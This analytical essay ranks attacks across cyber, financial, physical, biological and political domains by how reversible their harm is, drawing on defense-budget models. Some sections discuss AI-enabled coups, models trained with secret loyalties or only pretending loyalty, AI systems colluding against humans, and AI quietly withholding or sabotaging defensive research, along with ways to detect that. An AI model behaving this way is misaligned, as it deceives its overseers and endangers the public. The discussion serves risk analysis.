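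After a local attack, trucks from the next county can bring fuel to keep hospital generators running. In a national blackout, fuel depots and filling stations may have no power for their pumps, and every hospital needs a delivery at the same time. A wider outage therefore adds to the death toll both by exposing more people and by cutting off outside help.

Spare parts create a similar threshold. Suppose a region has six suitable spare transformers, which can all be installed at the same time in 6 weeks, while a new one takes 128 weeks to arrive and start working. The region could replace up to six destroyed transformers in 6 weeks, but replacing a seventh would take 128 weeks.

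| Transformers destroyed | Replaced from stock | Waiting for new ones | Total downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 30 transformer-weeks |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 548 transformer-weeks |
| 20 | 6 | 14 | 1,828 transformer-weeks |

In this example, destroying four times as many transformers causes about 61 times as much downtime. The numbers are invented, and losing a transformer doesn't always cut off anyone's power, as the Metcalf attack showed. But other numbers would still produce a sudden jump in downtime, because the jump comes from running out of spares. Past attacks on one or two sites could therefore be a misleading guide to an attack on twenty.

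After a cyber incident, defenders can run out of clean backups or of technicians. Maersk had 150 domain controllers, but one program could destroy nearly all of them because they were connected to the same network and ran the same software. An offline copy would have protected Maersk better than another hundred connected ones. In the CrowdStrike outage, companies lacked enough technicians who could reach each machine. A company whose staff can repair 500 computers a day needs two days to fix 1,000 and three months to fix 45,000.

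The chance to recover stolen money ends when the payment becomes final or the thieves convert the money into something nobody can freeze. After that, victims depend on someone having the reserves to repay them. Binance's customers were safe because the company could afford to cover the loss, but a theft several times as large might have left them in the same position as Mt. Gox's customers.

AI could make these thresholds easier to reach if it lets attackers hit many targets at once. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expects AI to favor attackers in the near term, partly because it speeds up finding and exploiting flaws more than it speeds up repairs across large organizations. It concludes that long-term security will depend more on resilience than on restricting access to AI models. Spare parts and offline backups also help after accidents and storms.

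### How the three domains compare

The grades below are judgments based on these cases. Deaths in a power cut count as physical harm, even if hackers caused the outage. Lohn points out that cyberattacks can in principle lead to disasters in almost all other domains, so cyber would look considerably worse if those deaths counted as cyber harm.

| Domain | Permanent share | Recovery time | Worst plausible loss | Spread among cases |
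|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Usually low, but high when treatment is delayed or secrets leak | Days to months, and never for some companies | Moderate: many deaths if hospitals across a country lost their systems together | Wide |
| Financial | Near zero for canceled trades, often more than half for stolen money that has moved on | Hours to ten years | Large in money: trillions of dollars in lost output, though few direct deaths | Wide |
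| Physical | Low if equipment survives, high in a long blackout | Hours to years | Very large: thousands of deaths or more from a long blackout, billions from nuclear war | Extremely wide |

The recovery times have the strongest evidence, because people recorded when shipping, payments and power resumed. The estimates of what share of the losses is permanent are rougher, since most damage estimates don't separate losses that were later recovered from those that weren't. The estimates of the worst plausible losses have the weakest evidence, and the one for cyberattacks could be too low because nobody has yet tried to disable a whole country's hospitals.

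The averages hide enormous differences within categories. In the physical column, Puerto Rico's last customers waited about 500 times as long for electricity as most people in Spain did, and the estimated death toll after the hurricane was more than 400 times as high. In finance, one group of investors got their money back the same evening, while another waited a decade.

Permanent harm can vary more within a domain than between domains. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, so a months-long blackout would probably do far more permanent harm than a repeat of that biological attack. The worst biological attack could still do more than the worst physical one, at least if nuclear war is excluded. But a planner who puts every biological project ahead of every physical one would guard against more anthrax letters before buying spare transformers that could prevent thousands of deaths.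 Ranking specific attacks, such as the destruction of many substations at once or the release of a contagious virus, would avoid that mistake.

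## Where do political attacks belong, and what does the whole ranking look like?

Political attacks are the hardest to rank. When a hospital or a power company is attacked, its operators want to restore their systems and can tell when they are working again, but after a political attack, the people responsible for repairs may be the attackers. There is also no agreed way to measure the loss of political rights in lives or money.

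Political attacks include influence campaigns and seizures of power, which differ greatly in how reversible their harm is. An influence campaign tries to change what people believe or how they vote. Its effects may fade, or voters may reverse them at the next election. A seizure of power puts someone in charge who can then dismantle the courts, elections and free press that might have removed them.

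### When influence becomes permanent

The effects of persuasion often wear off. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Alan Gerber and colleagues describe a field experiment in the 2006 Texas governor's race in which television ads moved voters considerably, but the effect faded within about a week. The effects of conversations with AI may last longer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that roughly 40 percent of the change in people's opinions remained after a month.

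A political attack timed for the last days before a vote can affect the result even if its effect on voters soon fades. Whether the harm is permanent then depends on who wins and whether voters can later remove them.

Romania reversed a suspect election result. Its Constitutional Court annulled the 2024 presidential election after accusations of Russian interference, and Romanians voted again in May 2025, about six months after the original first round. This remedy is risky, because a court that can cancel an election over foreign propaganda might one day cancel one because it dislikes the winner. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) called the annulment unprecedented, though Romania's democracy score rose slightly in 2025.

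In El Salvador, an elected government removed some of the main limits on its own power. President Nayib Bukele's party controlled Congress, which replaced the Supreme Court's judges. Bukele won a second term in 2024 even though the constitution banned immediate re-election, and Congress abolished presidential term limits the following year. If an influence campaign helps elect a leader who removes such limits, the effects can last for decades after voters stop believing the propaganda.

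### Two judgments about political harm

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying it didn't fit the framework's criteria. Those criteria rest on a definition of severe harm that includes only mass casualties and enormous economic damage. OpenAI didn't specify which of the five criteria persuasion failed. It said it would handle the risk in other ways, including a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions.

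Where political attacks rank depends largely on how severe harm is defined. Suppose propaganda swings an election in a country of 100 million people, and the winner abolishes future elections without killing anyone or harming the economy. Under OpenAI's definition, no severe harm has occurred. The EU's code of practice, which isn't limited to deaths and economic damage, requires companies that sign it to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation.

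OpenAI's decision is easier to defend for ordinary influence campaigns. Governments and parties ran these long before AI, and opponents can often answer them. But OpenAI's framework has no category for helping someone seize power by other means either. The closest category is cybersecurity, whose highest danger level covers a lone actor causing a catastrophe by hacking military systems.

Amodei ranks biology first among routes to mass destruction, but he worries more about seizures of power, which he expects mainly from large, established actors. He is most concerned about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that lead in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centers, and AI companies like his own.

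His main reason is that today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people often refuse to go beyond a certain level of cruelty. Armed drones controlled by AI wouldn't have that limit. AI could also read a whole population's messages and list everyone who seems disloyal, spread propaganda through assistants with years of information about their users, and advise rulers on strategy.

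These two judgments are compatible because OpenAI was considering a model's ability to persuade people, while Amodei was considering a government that combines propaganda with weapons and surveillance. Amodei has a commercial interest in one of his remedies, since a ban on selling advanced chips to China would hold back Anthropic's competitors. But his argument about human cooperation applies to any country.

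### Power without human cooperation

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar developed that argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads some power through society.

South Korea shows how much soldiers' reluctance to follow orders can matter. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers were slow to act, and enough lawmakers got inside to vote down the declaration within about three hours. An army of obedient robots might have kept enough lawmakers out to prevent the vote.

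Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which advanced AI could make a coup easier:

- **Open loyalty:** a head of state insists that military or government AI systems obey him personally, and uses them to replace people who might refuse.
- **Secret loyalty:** the head of an AI company has its models build hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of models, which eventually controls weapons.
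- **Exclusive access:** a few people keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, hack military systems or plan a takeover.

After such a coup, strikes and civil disobedience could become much less effective because AI could do the strikers' work. The new ruler could also replace the allies who had helped him. Forethought concludes that coup leaders might stay in power indefinitely.

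In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman asked how long a regime could last with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people can. Human institutions change their goals over time because their members die, change their minds and disagree about what the founders wanted. Engineers could copy an AI system exactly, keep the copies in many places, and repair any that changed. A regime could check each new AI system against the original, or ask the original to settle a dispute. They argued that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years if most of the world's economic and military power supported it.

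That argument is about what technology would allow, not what is likely to happen. It also assumes that the AI reliably does what the regime wants, since an exact copy of a flawed system has the same flaws. Forethought notes that someone who staged a coup with AI that only pretended to be loyal might soon lose power to it.

### How often have democracies recovered?

Many democracies have recovered after breaking down. Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg of V-Dem, a Swedish institute that measures democracy around the world, counted 99 periods between 1900 and 2023 when a democracy became substantially less democratic. In about 80 percent of them, the country stopped being a democracy. But over the last 30 years, 54 percent of these breakdowns ended in what V-Dem calls a U-turn, a recovery that soon follows the decline and usually brings the country back to roughly its earlier level of democracy.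 Countries that reversed the decline took about five years on average to do so.

These recoveries are often fragile. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) found that nearly 90 percent of countries that had returned to democracy since 1994 failed to maintain the level they had regained for five years, whereas about 82 percent of earlier recoveries lasted that long. Only two of the post-1994 recoveries, in Mali and Malawi, lasted five years, and both countries stopped being democracies in the sixth.

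One cause they identified is the people and laws that an autocratic government leaves behind. In Poland, the Law and Justice party lost power in 2023, but its allies on the Constitutional Tribunal and in the presidency obstructed the new government's reforms. But the finding for the period since 1994 rests on only about 20 cases, and a new decline doesn't always end in dictatorship.

V-Dem also found that, with the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy had returned to its earlier level after a decline lasting more than ten years. Nord and Lindberg called reversal after that point close to impossible. Hungary is now an important test of this finding. Viktor Orbán came to power in 2010, and V-Dem has classified the country as an electoral autocracy since 2018, meaning that it holds multiparty elections but falls short of democracy. Voters removed him in April 2026. *Hungary election*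 (Sasipornkarn and Janjevic, 2026) reported that Péter Magyar's Tisza party had won 138 of the 199 seats in parliament.

That is five more seats than the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution. RFE/RL's *Hungarian Opposition Leader Magyar Scores Landslide Win To Oust Orban* put Tisza's share of the vote at 53.6 percent. With six fewer seats, Magyar could still have governed, but he would have needed other parties' votes to amend the constitution that Orbán's party wrote. The election shows that voters can remove such a leader after 16 years, but it doesn't yet show that Hungary will regain its earlier level of democracy.

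The ten-year pattern also depends partly on how V-Dem defines a U-turn. A recovery counts only if it begins within five years of the end of the decline. Spain lost its democracy in the 1930s and regained it after the dictator Francisco Franco died in 1975. Chile elected a president in 1989, 16 years after a military coup. Neither recovery counts, because both dictatorships had been stable for more than five years. History therefore suggests that recovery can take decades and is still possible after ten years.

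The risk of a takeover easily exceeds the cutoff of one chance in a thousand over ten years. V-Dem counted 64 democratic declines between 1994 and 2023. With roughly 90 democracies in the world, that is about a 24 percent chance per democracy per decade. If 84 percent of declines lead to breakdown and 46 percent of breakdowns aren't soon reversed, the chance of losing democracy without a quick recovery is about 9 percent per decade. The figure is surely lower for rich, long-established democracies, and almost none of these takeovers involved AI. They show that a takeover lasting years is plausible, but they can't be used to estimate how likely a permanent one is.

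### Why past rates may not carry over

Past recoveries depended on things that AI could change. The table combines historical examples with the effects that Amodei and the researchers at Forethought expect AI to have.

| What reversed a takeover | Example | How AI could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Hungary, 2026 | Surveillance and propaganda could break up an opposition before it wins |
| Soldiers who were slow to act | South Korea, 2024 | Autonomous weapons could follow every order |
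| Strikes and protests | Poland, 1988–89 | AI could do the strikers' work |
| The ruler's death | Spain, 1975 | AI could keep pursuing the ruler's goals |
| Foreign armies | The Netherlands, 1945 | A large lead in military AI could make an invasion hopeless |

The last column contains predictions. Armies and ministries still depend on people, and an opposition could also use AI to organize, expose fraud or protect its communications. Amodei replies that such defenses would work only if the opposition had AI about as powerful as the government's. He also argues that even if rival states kept each other in check, each could still repress its own population.

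Past rates are an especially poor guide to the United States and China, which lead in AI. The United States hasn't had a democratic breakdown since 1900, and China hasn't been a democracy in that time, so neither has a record of recovering from one. Most of the evidence comes from countries that couldn't have used a technological lead to dominate others. A regime that could might remove the outside pressure that helped restore democracy elsewhere.

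### All five domains together

The table adds biological and political attacks to the earlier comparison of cyber, financial and physical attacks. Its confidence levels are judgments. High means recorded cases support the entry fairly directly, medium means cases exist but need a lot of interpretation, and low means the entry rests mainly on models or arguments.

| Domain | Permanent share | Recovery time | Worst plausible loss |
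|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | High, because deaths dominate (high confidence) | A few years (medium) | Ten million deaths or more (medium), possibly extinction (low) |
| Cyber | Usually low, except for delayed treatment and leaked secrets (medium) | Days to months, and never for some companies (high) | Many deaths if hospitals across a country failed together (low) |
| Financial | From near zero to more than half (medium) | Hours to ten years (high) | Trillions of dollars in lost output (low) |
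| Physical | Low if equipment survives, high in a long blackout (medium) | Hours to years (high) | Thousands of deaths or more from a blackout, billions from nuclear war (low) |
| Political: influence | Low, unless it decides who holds power (low) | Weeks to one term of office (medium) | As bad as a takeover if it puts the wrong person in power (low) |
| Political: takeover | High, because nobody gets the lost years back (medium) | About five years to several decades (medium) | Lasting rule over much of the world (low) |

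Biology ranks firmly above cyber and finance. The Dallas Fed's estimate of the cost of the 2007 to 2009 financial crisis is equivalent to at most 1.4 million deaths at $10 million per life, well below the toll of a pandemic that kills 10 million people. Influence campaigns that leave elections intact belong near the bottom, because voters can correct the result within a few years.

Takeovers are also fairly certain to take the longest to reverse, at least if nuclear war is excluded. Biology falls to the middle on this measure because schools and trade usually return within a few years of a pandemic. But recovery time is a poor basis for the overall ranking because it doesn't count the people who died.

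If the planner leaves out nuclear war, physical attacks rank third by worst plausible loss, behind biology and political takeover. If the planner includes it, they join those two at the top. The order of cyber and finance depends on what the planner counts, since a financial collapse would probably cost more money but a cyber attack on hospitals would kill more people directly.

### Where biology and political takeover change places

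The order of the top two depends on how many people a regime rules, how long it lasts and how much worse it makes their lives. Suppose a pandemic kills 10 million people who would each have lived another 25 years, a loss of 250 million years of life. If a year under a dictatorship is worth 5 percent less than a year in a democracy, a regime ruling 40 million people does as much harm each year as the loss of 2 million years of life. It would take 125 years to do as much harm as the pandemic.

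The table repeats this calculation for larger populations and a harsher regime. It leaves out killings by the regime, which would shorten every period.

| People under the regime | If each year is worth 5% less | If each year is worth 20% less |
|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 125 years | 31 years |
| 1.4 billion | 3.6 years | 11 months |
| 8 billion | 7.5 months | 2 months |

So biology ranks above a takeover of one medium-sized country unless the regime is harsh and lasts for a generation. A takeover of a very large country can become worse than the pandemic within a few years. The order therefore depends heavily on whether AI would let one country's rulers dominate others and whether it would keep them in power longer than past dictators.

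The figures for the largest populations are probably too high, because they assume that everyone would otherwise live in a democracy. Nord and colleagues estimate that 74 percent of the world's people already live under autocracies. A new regime would harm them only to the extent that it was worse than the governments they would otherwise have had, or prevented them from getting better ones.

Biology moves back to the top if we compare human extinction with an equally likely permanent world dictatorship, as long as life under the dictatorship is still worth living. A dictatorship that made the future 5 percent less valuable, as in Forethought's earlier example, would have to be 20 times as likely as extinction to cause the same expected loss, while one that made the future half as valuable would have to be only twice as likely. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either probability, so the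 order of these two extreme cases remains open.

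## Do switching attackers and shared dependencies upset the ranking?

The ranking compares the five domains one at a time. That works only if protecting one domain doesn't send attackers into another, and if a failure in one leaves the defenses in the others working. A group that finds a biological attack too difficult may shoot at substations instead. A cyberattack that shuts down a network of disease sensors also weakens biodefense.

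### An attacker who sees the defenses

Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, worked out how to divide a defense budget when the attacker sees the defenses at each site and then strikes where its expected gain is highest. The defender's best plan is to make that highest gain as low as possible. The defender spends first on the site most attractive to the attacker, until that site is no more attractive than the second. It then spends on both, keeping them equally attractive, and starts spending on a third site when the first two are no more attractive than the third.

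Suppose a group wants to do as much damage as it can and could attempt either a biological or a cyber attack. All figures in this example are invented. The biological attack would do $1,000 billion of damage and has a 10 percent chance of success, so its expected damage is $100 billion. The cyber attack would do $100 billion of damage and has an 80 percent chance of success, so its expected damage is $80 billion. The government has $400 million to spend on defense. Each $100 million lowers the chance of success by one percentage point if spent against the biological attack, or by ten points if spent against the cyber attack. Either way, it reduces that attack's expected damage by $10 billion.

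| Spent on biology | Spent on cyber | Expected damage, biological attack ($ billion) | Expected damage, cyber attack ($ billion) | The group chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $0 | 60 | 80 | Cyber |
| $300 million | $100 million | 70 | 70 | Either |
| $200 million | $200 million | 80 | 60 | Biology |
| $0 | $400 million | 100 | 40 | Biology |

A planner who expected the group to stick to biology would spend all the money on biology and predict $60 billion of damage. But the group would switch to cyber and do $80 billion. The best split is $300 million for biology and $100 million for cyber, which holds the damage to $70 billion whatever the group does. Powell's working paper *Defending Against Strategic Terrorists Over the Long Run* (2006) criticized the US Department of Homeland Security for a similar mistake. The department's method of managing risk didn't treat terrorists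 as fully strategic, which could lead it to misallocate a lot of money.

Natural threats, unlike attackers, don't switch targets in response to defenses. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) found in *Nature plays with dice* that defenders should concentrate money where it has the most effect against chance events, but spread it to protect the most vulnerable sites against a strategic attacker. Biology involves both kinds of threat, and one of the cases Powell analyzed in 2007 combines bioterrorism with natural outbreaks. Cleaner air in schools would still prevent influenza if every terrorist stopped using viruses, so switching wastes less of the money spent on biodefense than of the money spent on guarding a substation.

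### Whose values decide the budget?

Now suppose that 90 percent of the damage from the biological attack would be permanent, but only 10 percent of the damage from the cyber attack. A planner who counts only permanent loss still shouldn't put everything into biology, because the group would then choose the cyber attack, with an expected permanent loss of $8 billion. The $300 million and $100 million split lowers that loss to $7 billion, as long as the group breaks the tie by attacking computers. A few extra dollars for biology would ensure this. The two planners therefore choose almost exactly the same budget, even though one of them cares nine times as much about a dollar of biological damage as about a dollar of cyber damage.

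Powell's *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (2009) proves a general version of this result. The defender does best by minimizing the attacker's highest payoff, even when the two sides value the targets differently. The defender's own values affect only which target is hit among those the attacker likes equally. Mathews and Lowenberg's *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts of a State and a Terrorist's Choice of Attack* (2012) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. If a state knows which of two targets a terrorist prefers, it should protect that one more heavily, even if the state values the other more.

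This is a more serious problem for the irreversibility rule than the familiar objection that attackers switch targets. If planners knew exactly what attackers wanted, ranking domains by permanent loss would hardly help them decide how to spend the money.

But planners rarely know that. In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) assumed that the defender can only guess how much the attacker values each target. In that case, the defender's own values matter again. Suppose the attacker in the example might instead be a thief, who gains nothing from a virus and always attacks computers, with the same chance of success and the same damage. A planner who counts all damage should move the whole budget to cyber once the chance of a thief passes 50 percent. A planner who counts only permanent loss should keep $300 million in biology until that chance reaches about 97 percent.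 If the chance is between those two figures, where the $300 million should go depends on how much weight the planner gives to permanence.

The example also shows that spending too little on biology is worse than spending too much. Overspending by $100 million raises the permanent loss from $7 billion to $8 billion, while underspending by the same amount raises it to $72 billion because the group then chooses the virus. A planner who is unsure about the attacker's preferences therefore has good reason to err toward spending more on biology.

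There is a limit to how far spending should favor the most irreversible harms. Bier (2005), in a less technical account of the same model, noted that nobody would recommend spending the entire American security budget on smallpox, however terrible an attack might be. Attackers may not have smallpox, or may not want to infect their own communities.

### When a target is too secure

Bier's most surprising result is that a target can be too secure. Suppose the government in the example has spent its $400 million on biology, and the group is attacking computers. A separate cyber agency then spends $300 million, which cuts the expected damage from a cyber attack from $80 billion to $50 billion, so the group switches to the virus. Total expected damage falls to $60 billion, and the agency could report a success, but the expected permanent loss rises from $8 billion to $54 billion.

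A single planner would notice this, but separate agencies might not. Bier found that when defenders each protect only their own target, they have a reason to push attackers toward one another, and together they usually spend more than a central planner would. She also thought occasional small or moderate attacks could be a sign of a successful strategy. That is hard to accept for a hospital whose computers criminals have encrypted, and the death linked to the Synnovis attack shows that patients may depend on a supposedly repairable target.

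Some attackers would give up rather than switch. If the group in the example attacks only when it expects to do more than $65 billion of damage, spending another $100 million on defense, split equally between the two options, would lower the expected damage from each to $65 billion and prevent the attack. Defenses can deter or divert attackers only if attackers know about them, and in Bier's model the defender prefers to make its spending public.

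### What happened after airports installed metal detectors

In 1973, American airports began to screen all passengers with metal detectors, and hijackings fell. In a 1993 study, the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that kidnappings, assassinations and hostage-takings in seized buildings increased after screening began. Stronger embassies led to fewer seizures of buildings but more assassinations in the long run. Mathews and Lowenberg cite this work as strong evidence that terrorists respond to incentives. They also cite later research which found that terrorists attacked more businesses and private individuals as governments and armies protected themselves better.

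The direction of the switch is a problem for the irreversibility rule. Most passengers on hijacked planes in those years survived, while assassinations are irreversible. In a US National Science Foundation article about the research, Sandler concluded that when terrorists bypassed facilities and attacked people instead, the number of incidents may have fallen while the harm to people rose. Defenders can't assume that attackers who leave a protected target will switch to one where the damage is easier to repair.

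*Testing a rational choice model*, a study of airline hijackings, confirmed that metal detectors and police at checkpoints made new attempts less likely. But the policies it examined reduced hijackings by people who weren't terrorists, such as those who wanted to reach Cuba, and had no clear effect on terrorist hijackings. If screening didn't deter the terrorists, some of the later kidnappings and assassinations may have had causes other than screening.

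All of this evidence concerns people who already used guns and bombs and switched from one kind of violence to another. It is little help in predicting whether someone who wanted to release a virus would switch to hacking. In the past they probably wouldn't have, because the skills are very different. AI could make such switches easier, since the same model may be able to help with both a phishing campaign and a laboratory protocol.

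Whether attackers switching targets helps the irreversibility rule therefore depends mostly on what they want. It helps with a group that wants publicity or disruption and would settle for a blackout that engineers can repair in a day. It is irrelevant to the thieves who robbed Binance, because they wouldn't have released a virus if the exchange's computers had been more secure, and no amount of biodefense would have changed their target.

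Switching also doesn't strengthen the case for the rule when attackers want the damage to last. In the example, a group that cares only about permanent damage would value the biological attack at $90 billion and the cyber attack at $8 billion. Spending the full $400 million on biodefense lowers the first value to $54 billion, so the group still chooses the biological attack. Biodefense is still the right purchase because it makes that attack less likely to succeed. But if biology became too difficult, this group would look for another way to cause permanent damage, perhaps by destroying transformers across a country.

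### Too many targets to guard

Attackers who switch targets within a domain can be just as much of a problem. Bier showed that as the number of equally attractive targets grows, defending any one of them eventually stops being worthwhile, because the chance that attackers will choose it approaches zero. In biology, stockpiling vaccine against one pathogen may only lead an attacker to choose another.

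A defense that covers a whole class of targets prevents attackers from switching to an unprotected one within it. Schneier (2008) highlighted political scientist John Mueller's argument that protection makes sense only when it is feasible for an entire class of targets and losing one would have very large consequences. Air filters nearly meet the first condition, though an attacker could still choose a pathogen that spreads through food or water.

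Defenders can also go after the attackers. Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt the wolves, because hunting every wolf requires surveillance that a government or a powerful AI could abuse. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed where there is a choice, but pointed out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since nobody could put everyone in body armor. In Powell's 2007 model, the defender can guard individual sites and also spend money on borders, intelligence or operations against terrorists, which protect every site at once if they succeed.

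### Defenses that depend on other defenses

Computer security may protect other domains in a similar way. Buterin argued that cleaner air, fast testing and stronger immunity could stop even very contagious diseases, but he set three conditions for protecting more than a small community against an AI that is trying to take over the world:

1. Local authorities run physical security, including protection against disease and drones, and the hostile AI doesn't control all of them.
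2. The AI can't hack every other country's or city's defenses and shut them down immediately.
3. The AI doesn't control what people read and hear to the point where nobody wants to do the work of defending themselves.

He thought the first condition might or might not hold, because some police forces are local while others answer to a national command, and governments might all come to depend on one supplier. He was more hopeful about the second, because programmers can already isolate the most sensitive parts of a system and AI could help them find flaws before release. Some flaws would remain, either in unimportant software or because people's intentions are hard to specify, but he didn't think these had to affect the systems that keep people alive.

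For the third, he suggested that people use loyal AI models, running on their own devices, that warn them when someone is trying to manipulate them. Getting everyone to use one would be difficult, but he thought it might be enough over a short period for politicians, civil servants and a few key programmers to have one.

These conditions can change the value of spending in other domains. Suppose a country's biodefenses would prevent $10 billion of expected loss a year if all three conditions held, and nothing if any failed. If each condition has an independent 80 percent chance of holding, the expected benefit is about $5.1 billion a year. Better computer security that raised the second condition's chance to 95 percent would add almost $1 billion a year. A planner who looked only at cyber losses would miss this benefit, because all of it would be biological harm prevented. But if one of the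 other conditions were certain to fail, the extra computer security would add nothing to biodefense.

Some biodefense measures depend on computers more than others. A network that sequences airborne viruses and sends out warnings is exposed to hackers at every step, while a fan that pushes air through a filter needs electricity but no internet connection. Buildings with simple filters would therefore gain less from cyber defense than a national warning system would, and more from a reliable grid.

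OpenAI's Preparedness Framework recognizes a similar dependency. It warns that a model with strong hacking skills might get past the company's technical safeguards, such as isolated test environments and monitoring software. If the model could also carry out long plans without human direction, this "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks", including biological weapons. Once a model can give novices meaningful help with a known biological threat, the framework requires stronger information security as well as safeguards against misuse. A thief who copied such a model could run it without OpenAI's safeguards, so biodefense already depends partly on the security of a few data centers.

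This is a good argument for spending early on some kinds of cyber defense, even though most cyber harm is repairable. It supports securing AI companies, laboratories that hold dangerous genetic sequences, and disease-warning networks, but it gives much less support to protecting online shops from fraud. Defenses also rely on domains other than cyber, since computers need electricity and every defense needs healthy people to run it. To justify moving money from vaccines to computer security, a planner has to show that the security would prevent more biological loss than the vaccines would, or enough other loss to make up the difference.

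### Can a strong defense make up for a weak one?

In his 2024 conversation with Wiblin, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, Buterin said that a domain where attackers have the advantage isn't a disaster in itself, because domains that favor defenders can compensate. His example was the cannon, which made castles useless but didn't clearly shift war as a whole in attackers' favor. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum couldn't see how this would work, because strong cyber defense doesn't seem to help against a biological weapon, and physical warfare hugely favors attackers if you count nuclear weapons.

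Who is right depends on whether an attack must succeed in several domains or only one. Suppose an AI must hack the army, spread a disease and persuade officials to cooperate in order to take over a country, and has an independent 50 percent chance of succeeding at each. Its chance of succeeding at all three is 12.5 percent. If better computer security cuts the chance of the hack to 5 percent, the overall chance falls to 1.25 percent, so strong cyber defense makes up for weak biodefense.

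But if any one of the three would be enough, the AI can skip the hack and still have a 50 percent chance of success. Likewise, once terrorists who only want to kill people with a virus have it, secure banks and well-informed voters won't stop them. The commenter's objection is therefore strongest for the kind of attack that the irreversibility rule puts first.

Buterin's three conditions from 2025 also weaken his earlier claim. If hackers can shut down the sensors and ventilation, excellent biodefense can't make up for poor cyber defense.

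### Who builds the defenses?

Buterin assumed that the defenders would have AI almost as good as the attacker's. In *AI 2027*, the most capable AI systems side with each other rather than with humans. Commenting on Kokotajlo's post on the forum LessWrong, abramdemski objected that all the defensive technologies would then come from AI systems allied with the attacker. Those systems could fail to develop a technology that could block a takeover, or develop a version that didn't work.

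Tom Davidson, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, doubted that AI models could easily hide that they were holding back ideas for defensive projects. An AI company could ask its model for the 50 most promising projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. An excellent idea that appeared only on the experts' list would be some evidence that the model was holding back, and the company could train it not to. Davidson thought a company was unlikely to make this much effort, and wasn't sure how much it would help.

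Kokotajlo expected the warning signs to be too ambiguous, because an AI could work visibly on many useful defenses and neglect only the few that threatened its plans. He compared this to OpenAI, where outside experts could list reforms that would keep the company from gaining too much power. OpenAI isn't carrying out most of them, he argued, yet people don't agree that this proves bad intentions. Lukas Finnveden replied that a company's employees have more power over their own AI than a few nonprofits have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed that the situation would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI, but he was imagining leaders who trusted it.

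He also thought that Buterin's three conditions might prevent an AI from killing nearly everyone in one surprise attack but wouldn't stop it from winning a war. Even if no AI could hack France's power grid, France would still have to defeat an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies.

Having several rival AI systems might help, but Finnveden worried that they could all be hostile and agree to divide the world among themselves. Davidson asked why they would all side with each other instead of making a deal with humans, since any one of them could expose the rest. Finnveden supported offering such deals but didn't think the offers would reliably prevent a takeover.

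The objection is much weaker today, when the main attackers are human criminals and governments and defenders can choose among competing AI models. It also applies more to some defenses than to others. A technician with a particle counter can check whether an air filter works, no matter who designed it, but a deliberate flaw in a large security program is much harder to find if the best tool for finding it is the AI that wrote the program.

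## Does the ranking change which defensive services to build first?

Funders can't buy biodefense or cyber defense as a whole. They pay for particular services, such as a program that checks DNA orders or software that plans how to restart a power grid. Two services in the same domain can prevent very different amounts of permanent loss. Four questions help to compare them:

1. Does the service act before irreversible harm happens, or only afterward?
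2. Is AI the bottleneck, or is the real shortage in factories, equipment or organizations willing to use the service?
3. Does it help attackers as much as defenders?
4. Can it do its job with narrow authority?

Moulange's three steps for defensive acceleration partly overlap with this approach. A government or funder should first choose a strategic area, then develop defense-favoring technologies earlier, faster or further than others, and finally carry out a plan for getting them to defenders.

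### Tools that favor neither side

Moulange illustrates the second step with two kinds of biological software. The first, protein design programs, can help a vaccine developer block a disease, and can about as easily help someone make a disease worse. He considers these programs neutral but thinks neutral tools aren't good enough in a domain that already favors attackers, because improving both sides equally leaves the attackers' advantage in place.

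His contrasting example is microbial forensics, which can reveal whether someone engineered an organism and which laboratory it came from. Forensics helps defenders far more than attackers, though Moulange slightly overstates this when he argues that it gives attackers no advantage. An attacker with a copy of the software could check whether a design reveals its origin, or imitate another laboratory's habits.

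Moulange uses two questions from Jason Matheny, a former director of the American intelligence agencies' research arm, to sort technologies before anyone builds them. The first is how long a major rival country would take to turn the technology into a weapon after learning about it. The second is how long a terrorist group with the resources Al Qaeda had in the 2000s would take.

A rival country or terrorist group would probably never turn forensic software into a weapon. A rival country might need a few years to turn a protein design program into one, and a terrorist group much longer, unless AI guided it through the laboratory work. Software that finds security flaws does worst, because its output is already a list of ways to break in. But Matheny's two questions leave out what defenders gain in the meantime. If defenders get this software six months before attackers do, they can repair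 many of the weaknesses it would have exposed.

### Checking who orders which DNA

Many companies make DNA to order. A screening service compares each order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks whether the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. It can stop an order before anyone has made a pathogen.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, and its research partners compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other points at which defenders could interrupt a biological attack. None looked as promising, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, and an order shows who the customer is and what they want.

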